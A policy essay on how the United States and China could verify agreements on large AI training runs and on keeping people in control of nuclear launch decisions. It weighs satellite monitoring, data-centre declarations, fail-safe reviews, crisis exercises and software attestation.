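Whistleblowing needs no new technology. Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, and outsiders have learned of secret programmes from insiders before. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited it the following year. But an employee of a Chinese developer who passed information to American officials would risk prosecution for espionage. Unless both countries promised to protect anyone who reported to a joint body, whistleblowing would expose American violations far more often than Chinese ones.

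### Smaller sites and cheaper training

A developer could also avoid the threshold, or hide a run above it, by spreading the work across sites. Ten sites of five megawatts could share the run in the example, and none would attract attention. This is difficult because chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that eight groups of chips could train a small language model as well as a single cluster while communicating 500 times less. Google also trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres. Satellites would reveal less about a distributed run, but spreading the work does not reduce the number of chips, so chip records would still help.

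More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem for the rule because they also reduce the number of chips needed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden issued his order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Under the example's assumptions, that would require some 1,600 chips and a little over two megawatts. The trend may not have held exactly, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 chips, and the total computing used was well below a tenth of the threshold.

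A developer can also distil a stronger model, or improve one after its main training run, with far fewer operations than a new run would need. The governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring in more companies and smaller sites, which are the hardest for satellites to find.

A requirement to declare data centres might stay useful for longer than a requirement to declare training runs. Each government could list every data centre above 20 megawatts, with its location, its power supply and the number of AI chips in it. Satellite images could reveal sites missing from the list, and inspectors could count the chips in a few randomly chosen buildings without examining any AI models. The list would give each side an estimate of the other's computing power that it could partly check, but it would not show what the chips were computing. A site just under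 the 20-megawatt threshold would also not have to be declared, yet with H100 chips it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 230 days, and with newer chips it could do so faster.

Neither government has proposed even a bilateral list of buildings. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A bilateral list would fall far short of global governance, but if American inspectors entered Chinese data centres, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into its own.

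## Monitoring that would have given the Lima sentence substance

Satellites can photograph data centres but cannot show who decides on a nuclear launch. To check the Lima sentence, the two governments would first have had to read it as the rule set out earlier, that a person must order every launch and software may not do so by itself. That rule is precise enough, but it applies to software and procedures inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is among the most secret systems either state has.

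### Why missiles are easier to check

Software can change in minutes, unlike the warheads that New START's inspectors counted. In *AI Verification*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) warns that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term, because the owner could load different code as soon as the inspectors left. The pledge not to aim missiles at each other had the same weakness, since either side could retarget its missiles after an inspection.

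Mittelsteadt adds that inspectors may not understand the code, especially if machine learning produced it, and that a program leaves no visible mark on the equipment that runs it. Its owners also have strong reasons to keep it secret.

A total ban is also harder to verify than a numerical limit. New START limited a number, so one hidden missile would have put Russia slightly over the limit without changing the balance. A rule that *no* software may launch a weapon fails completely if there is one exception, however many launch centres comply. Inspectors have a poor record of finding what has not been declared to them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that nuclear safeguards designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every one of those weapons programmes came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

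A breach would also leave no traces abroad like those that exposed Chinese hackers. The first outward sign of a breach might be an automatic launch, in which case outside monitoring could not meet the American standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

One thing makes the task easier. Neither leader seems to want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, so the checks would have less to do with catching a cheat than with finding arrangements that one side has misjudged, or that its own leader does not fully know about. The possible measures look like this, from the least intrusive to the most:

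| Measure | What the other side would learn | What would stay hidden | Cost in secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine and law | The official rule, and later changes to it | Practice | Almost none |
| Exchanged written descriptions | The steps at which a person must act | Whether crews and equipment follow them | Low, if they omit timings |
| A fail-safe review with a shared summary | Who examined the system and what they looked for | The faults they found | Low to moderate |
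| Briefings and crisis exercises | How officials reason and whom they would call | Real procedures and war plans | Low to moderate |
| Demonstration on cleaned equipment | That the equipment shown needs people | Whether deployed equipment is the same | Moderate |
| Proof of the software running | That one computer still runs the same code | Every other computer | High |

### Doctrine, law and written descriptions

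The United States had already published most of what the first measure would require, including the 2022 commitment to human involvement before and after the president's decision. The government gave up little by publishing it. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon staff found the idea odd when he proposed such a statement in mid-2021, and that it got into the posture review almost because they had more pressing concerns. Publishing a rule lets outsiders notice when it disappears. If the government had not published its 2022 wording, Saalman could not have asked whether it was still policy.

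China has published less about command procedures and relies on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Zhu (2024), director of American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, argues in *Nuclear Fail-Safe* that this policy allows China to store warheads apart from missiles, which gives its leaders more time and makes an accidental launch less likely. Zhu suggests that telling the world so, explicitly or implicitly, could ease fears of a surprise attack. Such a declaration would be useful because it concerns the location of warheads as well as China's intentions. But the Pentagon believes many Chinese missiles now wait in silos for a rapid counterstrike, and such missiles are of little use without their warheads. If the Pentagon is right, China could no longer truthfully make the declaration about its whole force. Zhu considers the claim that China has moved to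 launch on warning unsubstantiated.

A government could go further by describing in writing who has to act at each step between the sensor and the missile crew, and what happens if that person does nothing. The second answer matters more because if the process stops whenever nobody responds, software cannot complete a launch by itself. A government can say this without explaining how its equipment works. An honest answer such as "the order goes ahead after a set time" would reveal an automatic system.

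Language would be a practical difficulty. In October 2024, former American officials and experts from other Asian countries met current and former Chinese officials and experts in Beijing to discuss nuclear fail-safe, the American term for safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The term does not translate easily into Chinese. *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), a summary of the meeting published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists four possible versions. One refers to managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident rather than preventing an unauthorised launch. Participants thought that a definition in the Chinese military's own vocabulary would be more useful to leaders than an academic one.

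Descriptions of the warning systems, where both countries are working on AI, would be the most sensitive. It would therefore make sense to begin with the transmission of the order and the launch crew, about which the United States has already published a good deal. Perry World House makes a related suggestion about software. Because the technology comes from commercial companies, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to those more easily than to a classified programme.

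### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear system for ways somebody could launch or detonate a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States has carried out two. In the first, from 1990 to 1992, a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended coded locks on weapons at sea and devices to destroy a missile after launch, as Zhu describes. Congress ordered the second in a December 2021 law. It ended in 2024, and officials briefed Congress on it, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

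The fail-safe meeting in Beijing ended on 13 October 2024, five weeks before Biden met Xi in Lima, and the American review was then nearly finished. Biden could have offered Xi an unclassified summary of that review and invited him to order a Chinese one. Neither step needed a treaty or a long negotiation, but there is no sign that Biden made the offer.

Such reviews appeal to governments because they involve no outsiders. The participants in Beijing agreed that a review required no treaty or verification, that no foreign inspectors would take part, and that each state could decide whether to share anything. On those terms, a review may make a country safer without its rival learning anything. It becomes monitoring only if the government publishes a summary or gives one to its rival.

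A useful summary would include the reviewers' names or at least a description of their independence (the Beijing participants suggested retired nuclear scientists, officers and defence officials). It would also state whether they had looked for any program able to issue or relay a launch order without a person, and how many of their recommendations the government had accepted. It could leave out every fault they found. A hostile reader could still learn something from it, for example that a country's communications had needed twenty repairs.

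The American record supports both the idea and the worry about secrecy. The commission's final report is public, but most of the review's recommendations remain classified, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). They took several years and two administrations to implement. NTI's document list includes the earlier report and the law behind the second review, but nothing the second review produced.

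Britain offers a stronger precedent. NTI (2026) reports that British officials told its delegation in London in October 2024 that the United States had always independently reviewed Britain's fail-safe arrangements every year. The officials nevertheless opposed an independent review on the American model and were only cautiously interested in being more open. Britain is a close ally that gets its missiles from the United States, so its willingness to admit American reviewers is weak evidence of what China would accept.

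Jaffery (2026), in a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, thinks that a Chinese review would somewhat reduce American concern about China's lack of transparency, but that reviews cannot replace arms control. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular reviews for a similar reason, as states dismantle the older agreements.

Chinese experts have continued to discuss the subject. Shen Dingli and Wu Riqiang, two well-known specialists in nuclear strategy, joined a second dialogue in October 2025, and the visiting delegation, led by former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, also met officials at China's foreign ministry (APLN (2025)). The organisers planned to seek a joint or coordinated statement on fail-safe from the two governments. NTI announced another meeting in Beijing on 12 November 2026. The Chinese government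 has given no public sign of ordering a review.

### Briefings and crisis exercises

Officials could also explain their procedures face to face, for which there are modest precedents. Two US defence secretaries visited the headquarters of China's nuclear missile force, Donald Rumsfeld in 2005 and Robert Gates in 2011. In 2025 the Chinese side invited American experts from outside government to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry was to host in Changsha in 2026.

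China could easily decide whom to send. Its foreign ministry's arms control department handles both nuclear weapons and AI, whereas in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zhu wrote that China would welcome hearing about the American reviews and might offer its own perspectives in return, if it did not feel pressured. In such briefings, the Americans would mainly learn what Chinese officials were comfortable saying.

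An exercise can show more, because the participants have to do something. Two teams might receive an ambiguous missile warning, or learn that an AI program has entered the other side's command network, and have ten minutes to respond. Jiang of Fudan University fears that one country's defensive AI could react automatically to suspicious activity and the other could mistake the reaction for an attack. He wants a military hotline for telling the other side that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that anyone would answer, because she thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

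A joint exercise would test Freeman's objection at no risk. If the Chinese team could not reply within the time allowed, both governments would know that the hotline needed a different procedure, such as written notices that a duty officer may send without permission. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California think tank, urges Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. IST also has a project on AI in NC3 and another, CATALINK, to build a communications system robust enough to use in a conflict.

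The players need not use their own country's command system. *Using digital twins to navigate uncertainty in nuclear weapons decision-making* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying such decisions with digital twins, computer models that imitate a real system. With a model of an invented country, both teams could change how much the software does and see whether people start approving whatever it recommends, without exposing either arsenal. This could show how time pressure and trust in the software affect decisions, which an inspection of equipment would miss. However, officials may not behave as they would in a real crisis, since neither side would want to show its rival when it would give way.

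### Demonstrating a launch procedure

A government could show foreign visitors how its crews launch a missile, using equipment without real codes, targets or message formats. The visitors would watch the crew receive an order, check it and act on it. They could then ask the crew to repeat the procedure with one officer missing, or with an order that no person had sent, and see whether the launch stopped.

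The United States could demonstrate its launch procedure without revealing much that is new. The National Park Service runs a retired Minuteman launch centre in South Dakota as a historic site, where visitors can see the consoles at which two officers had to turn their keys together. China has shown outsiders far less of its launch equipment, so the same demonstration would reveal more. The time a crew takes would also help an attacker estimate how long the missiles will stay in their silos, so the hosts could slow the procedure down or run it in stages.

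In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site to help their governments agree on how to verify limits on testing. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a Scripps News article carrying a CNN report of October 2026, reports that Chinese officials raised the idea of mutual visits to nuclear sites at meetings that year. The two sides discussed the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and Washington was open to discussing test sites too. The contacts were informal, and nobody is reported to have suggested visiting a command post. Paul Dean of NTI, who asked China for a pledge on human control in 2024 as a State Department official, called such visits "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure".

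The main weakness is that the equipment on display may differ from the equipment in service. A host who removes secrets from a console may also remove the part the visitors need to see. If the visitors chose a console at random from those in use, they could be surer that it was genuine, but the host would have to remove the secrets in front of them or let them see the console with the secrets still in it.

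### Proof that approved software is running

The most ambitious proposals concern the software itself. Mittelsteadt wrote mainly about military drones, but his method fits a launch system reasonably well. He observes that inspectors do not need to see everything. Engineers would divide a system into *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine, and *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that the quarantine zones contain AI. A checkpoint between the zones, either a small program or a physical barrier, would control which instructions can pass.

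In NC3, the warning and planning software could stay in quarantine, and the verification zone would be the device that accepts a launch order. If that device had no connection to the quarantined computers and took instructions only from a console operated by a person, an inspector could confirm that the quarantined software had no direct way to fire a missile, without ever seeing the warning algorithms. Mittelsteadt expects that most existing systems cannot be divided this cleanly and that engineers would have to introduce the separation gradually as they build new systems.

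Inspectors might look for AI chips, which would expose less than reading code. This is nearly useless as a check on nuclear launches, because the most plausible breach of the Lima sentence is a simple automatic trigger, which doesn't need AI chips. The Soviet Union built most of such a system with the electronics of the 1970s and 1980s.

After a first inspection, inspectors would need to confirm that nobody had changed the code. They could do this without keeping a copy of it, by recording its cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and comparing that with a later one. Mittelsteadt imagines a device inside the system that periodically computes the hash and broadcasts it. But a matching hash proves only that the code is unchanged, so someone must already have read the code to know that it was acceptable. Every routine security update would also change the hash, and the host would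 have to explain each change or let the inspectors back in.

Banks and cloud companies already use something similar, called remote attestation. The computer measures its software as it starts, signs the result with a secret key held in a protected part of the chip, and sends it to whoever is checking. In 2018 academic researchers extracted the keys that certain Intel processors used to sign their reports, which would have let them forge a report. Intel repaired the flaw, but a state attacking the chips in its own bunker would have more time and money than the researchers and could take the hardware apart.

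Each side would also distrust the other's chips. Physicists faced a related problem in checking warheads without revealing their design. They built a radiation detector around a 1970s processor, reasoning that its makers could hardly have planned a back door for such a use. A launch checkpoint could be equally simple, because it only has to detect whether a person has sent the order.

Mittelsteadt's last method uses an external sensor to monitor the faint radiation that electronic devices give off when they run. The sensor could learn the normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed. He cites research funded by the Pentagon's research agency in which such a system detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. That test used ordinary embedded computers, and he warns that ageing circuits or nearby power lines could change the signal. The method would be harder to use in NC3 because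 armed forces shield sensitive equipment so that nobody can pick up its emissions, and the host would have to remove that shielding for the sensor to work.

All of this would require attaching a rival's device, or one the rival helped design, to the system that launches nuclear weapons. Neither government is likely to accept that now, and the technology is not yet mature enough to justify asking. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues still listed tamper-proof hardware that protects secrets as a subject for future research.

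### A declared two-person rule

If both governments had declared in Lima that two people must authenticate every launch order, neither would probably have had to change much. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes the American two-person rule, under which no single person has the operational ability to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Zhu calls such a policy a key safeguard but does not say how Chinese units apply it.

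Authenticating an order means confirming that it is genuine, usually by comparing codes. Two officers could correctly authenticate an order that a program had written and sent, as long as the program had the right codes. The declaration would therefore need a second clause saying that only people hold the codes and that no software can use them without a person.

Two officers who both read "valid" on the same screen are a weaker safeguard than two who check separately. Similarly, one program that combines the data from two sensors can undo the benefit of having two.

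Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declaring country has 100 launch centres and that an observer starts out 95 per cent confident that it is honest. If a check would miss cheating with probability *m*, a check that finds nothing raises the observer's confidence to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × *m*). The table gives this new confidence for three ways of cheating.

| Check, with a clean result | Ten centres altered | One centre altered | A bypass outside the declared centres |
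|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ten centres chosen at random | 98.3% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Fifty centres chosen at random | Over 99.9% | 97.4% | 95% |

A staged demonstration gives no evidence of compliance here, because a cheating host would pass it as easily as an honest one. Random inspections are good at finding a widespread breach, which is what New START's inspections had to detect. They are poor at finding a single altered centre and useless against a hidden transmitter that can send orders to every missile. The table also assumes that an inspector always recognises altered software, which is optimistic.

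The demonstration would still show the observer how the rule is supposed to work and who is supposed to act, and the observer could compare this with other evidence. Missile crews have to travel to their posts, so satellites might reveal that a launch centre no longer had a crew. Intelligence from exercises might suggest that orders were reaching missiles faster than two people could check them. A defector might describe something different from what the hosts had shown. This evidence would mean little without the declaration, because there would be no stated practice for it to contradict.

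### Confidence-building or partial verification

One view is that the two countries can only build confidence. The most developed version of this argument, an article in War on the Rocks, is about AI agreements in general. It begins with the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control. If the parties limit what inspectors can learn, doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use it to demand more assurance. Better analysis software lets inspectors detect more, but it also lets them infer more about everything else. The article concludes that improving one part of verification can make another worse. The effect would probably be strongest in NC3, where each side has most to hide.

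*Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, gives a different reason for starting with conversation. Zhao thinks that widening gaps in perception now shape the US–China nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. If that is correct, briefings and exercises address the actual problem, and an inspection of launch consoles would check something that neither side is really worried about.

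Others think that partial verification is possible. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states could prohibit some military uses of AI if the bans were clear and states could check on one another. They consider verification difficult for any software-based military capability, but see several possible ways to achieve it. A report from the Center for a New American Security on why arms control succeeds or fails (CNAS, 2022) cites research which found that states resist limits on weapons that give them unusual access to enemy targets. By that test, a ban on automatic launch has better prospects than most proposals about military AI, since neither side would have to give up much that it wants. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic that some things about AI can be verified, but doubts that tools developed by industry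 will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

For the Lima sentence, the evidence favours starting with confidence-building, though for a slightly different reason from the one its supporters usually give. Partial verification of a launch console is technically conceivable, but it would require the governments to reveal many secrets to guard against a breach that neither has much reason to commit. As the table shows, it still could not rule out a hidden breach. A summary of a fail-safe review would reveal far fewer secrets. It could also identify dangers that the sentence doesn't cover, such as a warning system that combines several doubtful assessments into one confident assessment for the leader.

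An insincere government could publish a doctrine, describe its procedures and send officers to an exercise while building something else. Written descriptions are the best defence against this, because they give each side's intelligence services something specific to look for. The United States already collects information on Chinese missile exercises. If China had described in 2024 how a launch order reaches its crews, information from those exercises could have served as evidence for or against the description. This would have been weak verification, done with national technical means and without inspectors.

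Some related measures would help with false warnings. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes advance notice of missile launches as one of the more feasible steps after the Shenzhen declaration. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it gave the United States and others advance notice of its 2026 submarine missile test in the Pacific, as it had for a test in 2024. The think tank also proposes that China set up its own equivalent of the American and Russian risk reduction centres. The Beijing fail-safe participants had discussed sharing early-warning data. These steps can be checked by comparing launches with the notices, but they would not show who ordered a launch.

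Perry World House began its project on AI and nuclear risk in November 2026 to find measures that Beijing and different US administrations might accept, some soon and some much later. It doubts that Cold War-style treaties will work among three large nuclear powers, and thinks AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than either subject alone. The timing matters for engineers because most nuclear-armed states are modernising their command systems now, and a checkpoint that foreign inspectors could one day examine is far easier to design into a new system than to add to a finished one.
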